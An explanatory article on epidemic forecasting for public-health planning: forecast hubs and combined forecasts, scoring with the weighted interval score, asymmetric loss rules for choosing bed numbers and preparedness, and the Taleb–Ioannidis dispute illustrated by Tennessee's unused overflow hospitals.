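# Asymmetric risks and the case for combining forecasts in public-health decision-making

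## Epidemic forecasts and the decisions they inform

An epidemic forecast estimates a quantity in an outbreak that has not yet been observed, such as how many people hospitals will admit with influenza two weeks from now. Health authorities use these forecasts to decide how many beds, ventilators, staff and drugs to have ready. Models often give different forecasts for the same weeks, so an authority has to pick one model or combine several. The consequences of an error depend on whether the forecast is too high or too low, because spare beds tie up money and staff, while a shortage of beds leaves patients without care.

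Chile's health authorities faced such a decision in May 2020. COVID-19 cases had begun to rise fast, and by mid-month patients occupied more than 95% of the intensive-care beds in Santiago. On 12 May, the Instituto Sistemas Complejos de Ingeniería, a research institute in the city, received an urgent request for forecasts of bed demand, and it delivered its first report within 24 hours. Goic, Bozanic-Leal and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19: Short-term forecast of ICU beds in times of crisis*, explain that they forecast 14 days ahead because hospitals could create most kinds of extra capacity within a few days, for instance by postponing non-urgent procedures or converting paediatric rooms for adults.

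The team had several models and little time to find out which was best. One followed patients from diagnosis through intensive care to discharge, while the others were statistical and machine-learning models that could adapt faster to recent changes. Meanwhile, the head of the Chilean Society of Intensive Medicine reported that stays in intensive care had lengthened from 10 or 11 days to between 14 and 16. At the same rate of admissions, the longer stays would eventually fill about 40% more beds, so a model that still used the earlier figure would underestimate the number of beds needed. The team combined its models with a form of trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme values, and sent the result to the authorities.

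### What a forecast contains

In a hypothetical case, an authority must fix the number of staffed beds for a winter peak four weeks away, and three models put the need at 400, 550 and 900 beds. Each is a point forecast, a single value with no indication of how far off it may be. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020) explain in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* that a point forecast can mislead when the season will probably be either mild or severe. The mean of the possible outcomes then lies somewhere between the two, so an official who plans for the mean prepares for a medium-sized outbreak that is unlikely to happen.

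A probability forecast avoids this by spreading probability over the possible outcomes. Epidemic forecasters often report it as a set of quantiles. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile is 800 beds, the forecast gives a 90% chance that the need will stay below 800. The 0.5 quantile is the median. Two quantiles mark the ends of a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated frequency. If the 0.1 quantile in the same forecast is 400 beds, the 80% prediction interval runs from 400 to 800. The stated percentages can be wrong. If a model's intervals are habitually too narrow, outcomes will fall outside its 80% intervals more than one time in five.

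A combined forecast, called an "ensemble" in most of the literature, merges several models, known as component models. One common method takes the median of the models' values at each quantile level. If the three models in the invented case have 0.9 quantiles of 520, 800 and 1,300 beds, the combined forecast has a 0.9 quantile of 800. Averaging the three values gives about 873, and other methods give different results.

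A forecast estimates what will happen, given the data so far, while a scenario projection estimates what would happen under conditions that the modellers specify, such as a new variant or a certain level of vaccine uptake. Scenario projections often reach months ahead. In *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) match forecasts a few weeks ahead to short-term resource allocation, and scenario projections to longer-term decisions such as vaccination schedules.

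A forecast can change what people do, and so change the outcome it predicted. Lauer and colleagues point out that a forecast of a large outbreak may prompt measures that prevent it, making the forecast look wrong. Australian forecasters faced this problem in 2020–22. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, they assumed that existing policies would persist, though they knew their forecasts influenced policy. When a gap between forecast and reported cases matched the likely effect of a policy change, they counted the gap as a success. This is less of a problem for decisions about beds, since opening a ward does little to change how many people fall ill.

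### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub collects forecasts in one format from many teams and publishes a combined forecast. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub has done this since 2020 with support from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now coordinates it. CDC's *Behind the Model* describes the process. Hospitals report their COVID-19 admissions to a national database. Teams fit their models to those data, sometimes adding other sources such as wastewater measurements, and submit forecasts for the current week and the next three. Each forecast consists of at least 23 quantiles, which in the hub's original format ran from 0.01 to 0.99. The hub checks that each submission covers the right dates and contains the required values, then takes the median of the models' values. CDC publishes the result for the country and for individual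 states and territories.

CDC chose hospital admissions as the forecast target partly because hospitals report them widely and partly because managers can respond to a surge by expanding staffing or delaying elective surgery.

The practice is older than COVID-19. CDC started its influenza project, FluSight, as a competition for the 2013–14 season, and has run it every season since except 2020–21, when there was too little influenza to forecast. In the 2025–26 season, 34 teams contributed forecasts from 53 models, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). Hubs have spread beyond the United States. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes them as a standard format for coordinating modelling work and notes that time-stamped submissions allow a fair comparison of the models afterwards.

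In autumn 2026, CDC was publishing combined forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe chest infections in infants and older people. The RSV series, which CDC began publishing weekly in April, is the newest. The figures below come from CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions*, *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* and *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (all 2026).

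| Disease | Date of update | Week forecast (ending) | New US hospital admissions in that week | Groups (forecasts) contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 13 November | 28 November | 8,300 to 34,400 | 36 (46) |
| COVID-19 | 16 October | 24 October | about 3,600 (2,500 to 5,800) | 12 (13) |
| RSV | 13 November | 21 November | about 2,000 (1,200 to 3,000) | 12 (14) |

The influenza range is wide for a forecast of about two weeks. Its upper end is more than four times its lower end, and not far below the more than 40,000 hospital admissions in the busiest week of the previous season. A planner who reads only the middle of such a forecast ignores most of the information in it. CDC also cautions that combined forecasts may miss rapid changes in trend, and that single models can still outperform the combination, especially when it includes few models.

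Hubs commonly compare forecasts using the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, present it as an extension of the absolute error, the distance between a point forecast and the outcome. In the COVID-19 hub's format, the score averages twelve terms, one for the median and one for each of eleven prediction intervals. The median's term is its distance from the outcome. An interval's term is a penalty for its width plus the distance by which the outcome missed it, if it did. The width penalty is the width multiplied by half the probability that the interval leaves outside, so for an 80% interval from 400 to 800 beds it is 0.1 × 400 = 40. If the need turns out to be either 850 or 350 beds, the miss adds 50 and the term comes to 90. The WIS thus rewards narrow intervals in the right place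 and penalizes a miss of 50 beds equally in either direction.

Bracher and colleagues use a hospital-bed example to show why a score should account for how far a forecast was from the outcome. Two forecasts have 0.95 quantiles of 118 and 128 beds, and the need turns out to be 190. Both fall well short, but the higher forecast would have prompted somewhat more preparation, and it scores better on the weighted interval score (WIS). The lower forecast scores better on the older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome.

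For influenza, the CDC reports a relative WIS, which compares a model's score with that of a baseline that carries forward the previous week's admissions. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. In the 2025–26 evaluation, the combined forecast ranked 7th of 39 models.

### Three decisions that use forecasts

Forecast users want different things from forecasts. The UK Health Security Agency supplies 14-day forecasts of hospital admissions to the National Health Service in England. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) lists users ranging from ministers to local managers of beds and staff. A hospital manager may care mainly about the number of local admissions, while a national policy maker may care mainly about whether the epidemic is growing. Kennedy and colleagues found that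 a combination of models that does well for one purpose can do worse for the other.

Health authorities regularly have to decide how many staffed beds or consumables to provide, which amounts to picking a point on the forecast distribution. If the forecast is sound, providing the median leaves the authority short half the time. Providing the 0.9 quantile leaves it short only one time in ten, but more beds sit idle the rest of the time. How much to provide depends on how harmful a shortage would be compared with a surplus.

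Forecasts also inform decisions about how to divide a fixed supply. CDC's *About Flu Forecasting* lists allocating antiviral drugs and placing staff, beds and treatment resources among the uses of its forecasts. When the total is fixed, the division depends on each region's need relative to the others. If an authority shares out ventilators in proportion to forecast need, a model that is 30% too low in every region produces the same shares as a perfect one, though the same error would be serious for an authority deciding how many ventilators to buy. An error confined to one region distorts the shares.

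Sometimes the decision is whether to prepare, for example by opening a surge ward or cancelling elective operations. The useful forecast here is the probability that the need will pass some threshold. The English forecasts include such a probability for the trend. The agency counts a rise of at least 20% over the two weeks as an increase, and if 350 of 500 simulated futures show such a rise, it puts the probability of an increase at 70%. Whether 70% is enough to act on depends on the cost-loss ratio (C/L), which is the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared when the event comes. If opening a ward costs £1 million and not having it when it is needed costs £5 million, the ratio is 0.2.

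### The argument for combining

The case for relying on a combined forecast when costs are unequal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under-prediction and over-prediction have different costs.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which component model will err in the costly direction.
3. Combining the component models reduces the decision-maker's exposure to that error.

So the decision-maker should prefer the combination to any single model.

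The first premise is that the loss function is asymmetric. In decision theory, a loss function assigns a penalty to each pairing of a forecast or action with an outcome, and an asymmetric one penalizes an error in one direction more than an equal error in the other. The premise does not specify which direction is worse, and this may depend on the decision.

People who run combined forecasts have said things close to the second premise. CDC writes in *Behind the Model* that it can be difficult to predict when an individual model will outperform the combination. Kennedy and colleagues find it hard to know in real time which models deserve more weight, and the Australian forecasters found that a model's recent ranking did not reliably predict its later ranking. But these remarks are about overall accuracy, while the premise is about the direction of the error. A planner might have good reason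 to think a certain model forecasts too low without knowing how it will rank next month.

"Exposure" in the third premise can mean the chance of a very large shortfall or the average loss over many seasons, and a method that lowers one need not lower the other. The premise also requires that the models' errors differ. CDC gives the example of a dataset that omits certain populations. If every team uses it, the combined forecast will reflect the omission too. Combining forecasts does not remove such a shared bias, which is an error in the same direction across all or most component models.

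The conclusion compares the combination with a single model that the authority must choose in advance, not with the model that proves best in hindsight, which nobody could have known to choose. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) makes a related recommendation, describing ensembles as "natural candidates" for forecasts that inform high-stakes public-health decisions because they have been accurate and robust in many fields. A good record on a measure such as the WIS is not enough to support the argument from asymmetric risks, because the WIS treats errors in both directions alike.

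## How unequal costs change the best decision

Let x be the number of beds an authority provides and y the number that patients turn out to need. The error is e = y − x, so a positive error is a shortage and a negative error is a surplus. A loss function that depends only on the error is symmetric if loss(e) = loss(−e) for every e, and asymmetric otherwise. Some real costs depend on more than the error. For example, a shortage of 20 beds is much more serious for a hospital with 40 beds than for a network with 2,000. The rules below assume that only the error matters.

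### Two asymmetric loss functions

The simplest asymmetric loss is piecewise linear. Each missing bed costs u and each idle bed costs o:

loss(e) = u × e if e > 0, and o × |e| if e ≤ 0

The graph is a lopsided V with its lowest point at zero. Statisticians call this function pinball loss, or "lin-lin" loss. If u = 9 and o = 1, ten missing beds cost 90 and ten idle beds cost 10. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (Van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) scales the two slopes to add to one, which changes the unit of cost but not the best decision. If the slopes are equal, pinball loss is proportional to the absolute error.

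Under pinball loss, the fiftieth missing bed costs no more than the first. That may be wrong for a hospital that can absorb a small shortage by stretching its staff but has to turn patients away in a large one. The linear-exponential or "linex" loss, which Varian introduced in 1974 in work on real-estate assessment, allows for this:

loss(e) = b × [exp(a × e) − a × e − 1]

The positive number b sets the scale of the function, and a sets how lopsided it is. When a is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially with a shortage and roughly linearly with a surplus. Linex loss is nearly symmetric for small errors but becomes highly asymmetric as they grow. With a = 0.05 and b = 1, the loss is about 0.7 for a shortage of 20 beds and 0.4 for a surplus of 20, compared with about 142 for a shortage of 100 and 4 for a surplus of 100.

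### How much to provide

Suppose an authority has a probability distribution for the need and its costs follow the pinball loss. It has pencilled in x beds and is considering one more. If the need exceeds x, the extra bed saves u. If not, the bed stands idle and costs o. Adding it is worthwhile as long as u times the probability of needing it is greater than o times the probability of not needing it. The more beds there are already, the less likely it is that patients will need the next one, so at some point the two sides balance. Writing F(x) for the probability that the need is at most x, this happens when

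u × [1 − F(x)] = o × F(x), which gives F(x) = u / (u + o)

The best provision is therefore the u/(u+o) quantile. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) point out in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* that this holds for a distribution of any shape.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, call u/(u+o) the critical fractile and note that multiplying both costs by the same factor leaves it unchanged. An authority therefore has to decide how many idle beds it would accept to avoid one missing bed, but it doesn't have to price a missing bed in pounds.

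Planners may find it more natural to state a cost C for each bed, used or not, and a loss L for each patient who needs a bed and does not get one. An idle bed wastes its price, so o = C. A missing bed causes the loss L, but the authority has saved the price of the bed, so u = L − C. Then

u / (u + o) = (L − C) / L = 1 − C/L

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, give this level for an authority buying a resource for a single location. Using L itself as the cost of a missing bed is an easy mistake. If a bed costs 1 and an unmet need costs 2, the correct quantile is the median, but a planner who sets u = 2 and o = 1 would choose the 0.67 quantile.

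### An example with 200 beds

Suppose the peak demand for beds follows a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40. A missing bed costs 9 and an idle bed costs 1, which is the same as C = 1 and L = 10. The critical fractile is 9/10. The 0.9 quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the best provision is 200 + 1.28 × 40, or about 251 beds.

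| Beds provided | Chance of a shortage | Expected missing beds | Expected idle beds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 160 |
| 225 | 27% | 6.5 | 31.5 | 90 |
| 251 | 10% | 1.9 | 53.2 | 70 |
| 275 | 3% | 0.5 | 75.5 | 80 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 100.1 | 101 |

Providing the mean costs more than twice as much as providing the 0.9 quantile. The 0.9 quantile leaves 53 beds idle on average, which would look wasteful to an auditor who considered only bed use. Raising the number to 300 means the authority almost never runs short, but the extra idle beds cost more than the shortages they prevent.

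Nobody knows u and o precisely, but the cost curve is fairly flat around its lowest point, so a moderate error in their ratio adds fairly little to the expected cost. If a missing bed really costs 9 times as much as an idle one, the lowest expected cost is 70. An authority that thought the ratio was 19 would provide the 0.95 quantile, about 266 beds, at an expected cost of 74. If it thought the ratio was 4, it would provide about 234 beds, at an expected cost of 78. Ignoring the asymmetry altogether would raise the expected cost much more than either error.

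The margin above the mean also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, Christoffersen and Diebold's formulas give an expected cost at the best provision of (u + o) × s × φ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations the provision lies above the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. In this example, the expected cost is 10 × 40 × 0.1755, or about 70. Both the margin and the expected cost are proportional to s, so halving s would halve both, even if the mean forecast stayed at 200.

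A fixed safety margin is a poor substitute for the quantile rule. If an authority always adds 51 beds, it will have too few when uncertainty is high and too many when uncertainty is low. In a quiet period with a standard deviation of 10, the best provision is about 213 beds, with an expected cost of 18. Keeping the 51-bed margin has an expected cost of 51, which is worse than the 40 expected with no margin. Christoffersen and Diebold found that, under both linex and pinball loss, a margin tuned to average conditions does worse than using the mean when uncertainty is low enough.

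Under linex loss with a normal distribution, the best choice is the mean plus a/2 times the variance. If a = 0.05, that is 200 + 0.025 × 1,600 = 240 beds, which is the 0.84 quantile. If the standard deviation doubles to 80, the best provision rises to 360 beds, the 0.98 quantile. An authority whose costs escalate in this way therefore has to choose a higher quantile as uncertainty grows, rather than keep to a fixed one.

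All of these calculations rely on the forecast distribution being correct. If the true standard deviation in the example were 60 instead of 40, the authority would still provide 251 beds but would run short about one time in five instead of one in ten. The decision depends on the upper part of the distribution, where a forecaster has the fewest past observations to check it against.

Records of past demand can make this worse when supply limits what they capture. Kumar and Mouchtaki study sellers who know only what they sold, which cannot exceed what they had in stock. Bed occupancy has the same limitation, since a full ward's occupancy shows its capacity rather than the number of patients who needed a bed. If past stock never rose above a certain level, more sales data cannot show how far demand exceeded it. In Kumar and Mouchtaki's calculations with 50 past observations, replacing one with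 an observation of full demand reduced the worst-case excess cost of a standard method by about 23.5%. That would be a reason for a hospital to count the patients it transferred or put on a waiting list.

*Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) uses the rule to decide how many inpatient beds to request before doctors have decided which emergency patients to admit. Demand here is the number of coming admissions minus the beds already requested that will become free in time. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) applies the rule to emergency-department numbers and demand for COVID-19 tests, with a critical fractile of 0.7 motivated by earlier research on hospital staffing. That fractile implies that a shortage costs about 2.3 times as much as an equal surplus.

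Preparing for too much demand can also cost more than preparing for too little. *A discrete event simulation approach for reserving capacity for emergency patients* models a radiology department that has to decide how many slots to keep free for emergencies. Its managers would rather pay overtime than leave equipment idle, so the model sets the cost of an idle slot at twice that of an overtime slot. Ignoring a cap on overtime, the best number of slots to reserve is the 1/3 quantile of emergency demand, which is below the median. Which error costs more in an epidemic has to be determined separately, from evidence.

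### Whether to prepare

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) adapts a rule from weather forecasting to all-or-nothing preparations, such as opening a surge ward. Its example is an authority deciding in autumn whether to prepare for a severe influenza season.

| Action | Severe season | Normal season |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | C | C |
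| Do not prepare | L | 0 |

If the probability of a severe season is p, preparing costs C for certain and not preparing costs p × L on average. The authority should prepare when C < p × L, that is, when p > C/L. The surge ward discussed earlier costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £5 million, so the authority should open it whenever the probability of needing it exceeds 20%. At a probability of 25%, the ward will go unused three times in four, but opening it is still cheaper on average.

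The table assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss. If the ward would prevent only half of the £5 million loss, preparing would save £2.5 million, and the threshold would rise to 40%.

Estimating C and L is hard. For influenza, Gerlee and colleagues include publicity campaigns, extra vaccine doses and the staff to give them in C, the cost of preparing. L, the loss, includes hospital care, missed work and damage to health, some of it long-lasting. They think the exact ratio of C to L is impossible to establish, but that decision-makers could estimate it if they put a monetary value on health.

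Authorities with different cost-loss ratios may prepare for different seasons even if they use the same forecasts. One influenza model, CU-BMA, put the probability of a severe season at 0.385 in 2015–16 and 0.545 in 2017–18. Only the 2017–18 season was severe. An authority with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 would have prepared only in that season. An authority with a ratio of 0.3 would have prepared in both, and both decisions would have been right given the forecasts at the time.

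Gerlee and colleagues also compare two forecasts that are equally far from the truth, one too high and one too low. If the two lead to different actions, following the high forecast costs C − p × L more on average, where p is the true probability of the event. The high forecast is therefore cheaper to follow when p exceeds C/L and more expensive when p is below it. Even when the potential loss is large, over-prediction is the more harmful error if the event is rare enough or preparing is expensive enough.

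The rule for preparing and the rule for how much to provide are closely connected. In *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital that expands if its forecast exceeds its current capacity. They show that the right forecast to use is the 1 − C/L quantile, because it lies above the capacity exactly when the probability of exceeding the capacity is greater than C/L. In the 200-bed example, a hospital that already has 240 beds has about a 16% chance of needing more. It should expand if C/L is 0.1, since the 0.9 quantile of 251 beds is above 240, but not if C/L is 0.2, since the 0.8 quantile of 234 is below 240.

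### A cautious forecast or a cautious action

In the 200-bed example, the forecaster's central estimate stays at 200, and the authority adds caution by providing 251 beds. A forecaster could instead build the caution into the forecast by choosing a model or central estimate that leans towards the costlier outcome.

From the end of January 2020, Petropoulos and Makridakis published forecasts of the world's cumulative confirmed COVID-19 cases ten days ahead. In *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (2020), they chose between an additive trend, in which cases rise by a similar number each day, and a multiplicative one, in which cases rise by a similar percentage. The additive trend sometimes did better on the usual statistical criteria for choosing a model, but they used the multiplicative trend "given the asymmetric risks involved", because they thought it better to forecast too many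 cases than too few.

Their forecast for 10 February was 209,000 cases, and the reported total was just under 43,000. They suggested that containment measures and under-reporting might explain much of the gap. The next forecast was too high by only 7.7%. The two after that were too low, at 83,000 against a reported 88,000 on 1 March and 112,000 against almost 127,000 on 11 March. Choosing the steeper trend did not reliably produce forecasts above the reported totals. Readers also could not tell how much caution each forecast contained. With a 0.9 quantile, the chance that the outcome exceeds the forecast is supposed to be 10% every time.

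Their choice still has some merit. They started with only ten data points, which are weak evidence about which trend will continue. When the data cannot settle which model is right, it is reasonable to choose between them by the consequences of each mistake. A cautious point forecast also makes sense if the reader will act on a single number and the forecaster knows that reader's costs. In the example, an official who plans for the headline figure will do better with 251 than with 200.

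Alternatively, the forecaster can publish the full distribution they actually believe, and each user can take the quantile that fits their costs. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concludes that forecasters generally need to provide the whole distribution, because forecasting the mean is best only in a very limited class of situations. In public health, the main reason to publish the distribution is that one public forecast has many users, and no single cautious number suits them all. Suppose three users take their quantiles from the same published distribution, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40. One with the radiology department's costs would provide 183 units, one with a critical fractile of 0.7 would provide 221, and one with a critical fractile of 0.9 would provide 251.

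Reporting an honest distribution also avoids counting the same caution twice. Suppose the forecaster in the example raises the whole distribution by 51 beds to be safe, and the authority, unaware of this, takes the 0.9 quantile. The authority will then provide about 303 beds, at an expected cost of 103 instead of 70. Petropoulos and Makridakis reduced this problem by explaining their deliberate choice of a steep model and publishing prediction intervals, and they suggested that risk-averse readers focus on the worst-case scenarios. But the intervals came from that same model, so a reader who followed this advice would have added caution to a forecast that already contained some.

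Forecast hubs use scoring rules that favour honest distributions. A forecaster minimises the average pinball loss at a given quantile level by reporting the true quantile, and the weighted interval score (WIS) is a weighted sum of these losses. A team that shifts its quantiles upwards out of caution should therefore expect a worse score. The individual losses are asymmetric, but the hub's quantile levels lie evenly on either side of the median, so the asymmetries cancel in the total. Gerding and colleagues explain that one can read the WIS as an average over decision-makers with different costs. They add that the usual equal weighting was chosen to approximate another standard score, not to reflect any particular public-health decision.

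A forecast can therefore have a good average score but a poor estimate of the quantile a user needs. An authority with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 depends on the 0.9 quantile, which is one of 23. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that a forecast that is nearly optimal for one loss function may do poorly on another. They propose a way of combining forecasts for users whose costs the forecaster does not know. For a broad class of loss functions that the true quantiles minimize, the combined forecast's average loss exceeds that of the best component model by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts. The best component model can differ from one loss function to another.

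Publishing a distribution demands more of users, who must know their own costs and be willing to act on a number well above the middle of the forecast. It also doesn't help much if the tail of the distribution is wrong. For a regular hub with many users, though, these problems seem smaller than having an unknown amount of caution built into the forecast. Petropoulos and Makridakis were in a different position because they were forecasting a new disease with almost no data.

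### Why a biased forecast may still be a good one

If forecasters build caution into their forecasts, the forecasts will look biased. Economists have often treated bias as a sign that forecasters are using information badly, but Patton and Timmermann (2005) explain in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* that this judgement rests on an assumption about costs. If the loss is the squared error, the best possible forecast is right on average and its one-step-ahead errors are unrelated to each other, so an over-prediction this week does not help predict next week's error. Neither property has to hold when the loss is asymmetric.

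Given the costs in the bed example, a forecaster who must publish a single number should publish 251, even though the average outcome is 200. This forecast is too high by 51 on average, but correcting that bias would more than double the expected cost.

Forecast errors become correlated when uncertainty changes over time. Suppose the standard deviation is 40 during an epidemic wave and 10 in the quiet weeks between waves. The best margin is 51 beds during the wave and 13 between waves, so the forecasts will be far too high for several weeks in a row and slightly too high for several more. A critic could roughly predict each week's error from the previous one, even though the forecaster is using all the available information. If uncertainty stays constant, the best margin under these loss functions does too, and one-step-ahead errors should show no such pattern.

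Patton and Timmermann used this last result to examine 84 quarterly consensus forecasts of US inflation from 1983 to 2003. The forecasts were too high on average, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, so they were not optimal under squared error. But the researchers found no sign that the uncertainty changed over the period, and no significant correlation between the errors. The bias was therefore consistent with forecasters having good reasons to avoid under-predicting inflation.

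They also propose a test that works when uncertainty changes. Under pinball loss, the best forecast is always the same quantile, so the outcome should exceed it at a steady rate, and nothing the forecaster knew beforehand should help to predict when. If an authority aims for the 0.9 quantile of next week's bed need, it should run short in about one week in ten. If the shortages come mostly when admissions have been rising for two weeks, the forecaster has neglected the rise, and deliberate caution does not explain the pattern. The test does not suit linex costs when uncertainty changes, because the best quantile then changes too.

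Passing the test does not show that a bias was deliberate. A forecaster who added 51 beds every week through a spreadsheet error could also pass if uncertainty stayed constant. The two cases differ in whether the bias fits the costs. If the need exceeds the forecast one time in ten, the forecast is right for someone who considers a missing bed nine times as costly as an idle one. An authority can compare that ratio with its own. If it considers the two errors equally costly, the forecast is too high for that authority, whatever the forecaster intended.

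## Whether under-prediction costs more in an epidemic

The 200-bed example assumed that a missing bed costs nine times as much as an idle one. In a real epidemic, someone has to justify such a ratio. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, disagreed publicly about how to do this in June 2020. Both were well-known critics of COVID-19 forecasting. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that Pierre Pinson and Spyros Makridakis persuaded them to publish their positions simultaneously. Both then wrote longer versions with co-authors.

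### The case for fearing under-prediction

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, start from the fact that infections multiply. If new infections grow at a daily rate r, their number rises from X₀ to X₀ × exp(r × t) after t days. Suppose there are 1,000 new infections a day and a forecaster expects 10% daily growth for 30 days. The forecast is then about 20,100 new infections a day. If the true rate is 12%, the number will be about 36,600, and if it is 8%, about 11,000. An error of two percentage points in the rate therefore leads to an under-prediction of about 16,500 if the forecast rate is too low, or an over-prediction of about 9,100 if it is too high.

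A good probability forecast already reflects this skew in its upper quantiles, so a planner who adds an extra margin for the skew counts it twice. Delay affects losses more directly. If infections grow 10% a day, they roughly double in a week, so a measure that starts a week late faces an outbreak about twice as large. Taleb and colleagues argue that an outbreak is cheapest to stop at the very beginning, and that waiting for better data in early 2020 led to thousands of deaths. Unlike a death, the decision to open an unneeded ward can be reversed.

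Taleb and colleagues also object to judging an epidemic by the risk to one person. Ioannidis had compared the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65 in the worst-hit places with the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles. They reply that car accidents are not contagious, so a small individual risk can still become a very large collective one in an epidemic.

Their last argument is that outbreak sizes are fat-tailed, meaning that enormous outbreaks are rare but far more common than a normal distribution would suggest. Cirillo and Taleb had earlier described the death tolls of 72 outbreaks with a tail parameter, α. Among large outbreaks, a toll ten times higher is about 10^α times less likely. If α were 1, outbreaks ten times deadlier would be ten times rarer, and each size class would add equally to the average toll. Cirillo and Taleb estimated α to be below 1, so the largest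 outbreaks dominate and the average of past tolls never stabilizes as more outbreaks are added. The world's population limits the true average, but past data are a poor guide to it. Taleb and colleagues reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for losses from which a society could not recover, comparing its use there to its use for Russian roulette.

Fat tails do not determine how many beds to provide, and the quantile rule still works for that decision even when the distribution has no finite average. The argument about ruin is stronger for measures meant to stop an outbreak altogether, such as early quarantine for travellers, which Taleb and colleagues recommend. They regard lockdowns as the result of neglecting such measures.

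### The harms of over-prediction

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, accept that drastic action makes sense while tens of millions of deaths are still possible, but object to continuing it after better data have made such a toll implausible. Taleb and colleagues had compared early action to putting on a seat belt before an accident or insuring a house before a fire. Ioannidis and colleagues answer that a seat belt costs next to nothing, whereas a long lockdown may be like paying more for fire insurance than the house is worth. They think the seat-belt comparison suits hand washing and masks.

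Planning for the worst case also requires deciding how extreme a case to plan for. Ioannidis and colleagues ask whether an authority should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and how much harm it should accept in doing so. They argue that if it considers extreme outcomes of the disease, it should also consider extreme outcomes of the response. One of their examples is a projection that prolonged lockdown could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. In the final version of their paper, they conclude that any assessment of asymmetric risks has to consider health, the economy and society together.

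The two sides also dispute the outbreak data. Ioannidis and colleagues call the 72 outbreaks a badly biased sample, because thousands of smaller ones never entered the historical record. Taleb and colleagues reply that the analysis concerns only outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random subsets of 30 give similar values of α. This check is weaker than it looks, because removing outbreaks at random doesn't reproduce the effect of systematically omitting smaller ones. But omitting small outbreaks doesn't necessarily change how quickly probability falls with size among the very largest. It matters more for estimating the chance that a newly detected outbreak will become one of the largest. Planners need to know that chance, which could be much lower than the 72 cases suggest.

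The evidence on harm from over-prediction is uneven. Ioannidis and colleagues report that heart-attack patients stayed away from hospitals, that hospitals delayed cancer treatment, and that hospitals with few patients laid off staff. They describe the share of excess deaths that came from avoided care as "unknown, but probably large". Some patients would have stayed away for fear of infection even if every forecast had been accurate, so only part of this harm is due to over-prediction. The tuberculosis figure is a forecast several years ahead, and Ioannidis and colleagues otherwise distrust such forecasts.

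### Tennessee's empty beds

Their list of failed forecasts includes one for Tennessee. At the start of April 2020, a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, predicted that the state would need about 15,500 inpatient beds, 2,500 intensive-care beds and nearly 2,000 ventilators at the peak. Within days, the institute cut these figures to 1,232, 245 and 208. The state had 7,812 beds available, according to NewsChannel 5's *New model predicts dramatic COVID-19 flattening in Tennessee*, so the forecast went from a shortage of more than 7,000 beds to a surplus of about 6,600.

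The revised model took account of the governor's new stay-at-home order, so the lower forecast does not mean that the first one was simply a mistake. A doctor who had campaigned for the order warned that the new figures assumed full compliance. But the order cannot explain the whole drop, because the forecast for South Carolina also fell sharply and that state had no such order.

Tennessee then built overflow hospitals in Memphis, with 402 beds, and Nashville, with 67. Neither treated a patient. The Memphis site cost $51.3 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *$51M Tennessee COVID-19 overflow hospital closes without treating any patients*, or roughly $128,000 a bed. Workers finished it on 9 June, two months after the forecast fell. The state had chosen to keep building as a precaution, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole cost to the forecast. In the Tennessee Emergency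 Management Agency's *Memphis & Nashville Alternate Care Sites Reflect Tennessee's Monumental Response to COVID-19* (2021), the governor calls the sites a "margin of safety".

Postponed operations cost far more than the building work. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Tennessee Hospital Association that hospitals would lose $3.5 billion in revenue by the end of June because of limits on surgery and a steep fall in patient numbers. Lost revenue is a poor measure of harm to patients, because after a three-month delay a hospital may still recover the income from a hip replacement, but a patient who needed cancer surgery may be permanently worse off.

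The same institute's forecasts could also be too low. Its 31 March forecast of the need for intensive-care beds in New Jersey was good at first but then too low. In New York, it was first far too high and then too low. An authority that discounted these forecasts because of their errors in Tennessee would have made matters worse in New Jersey.

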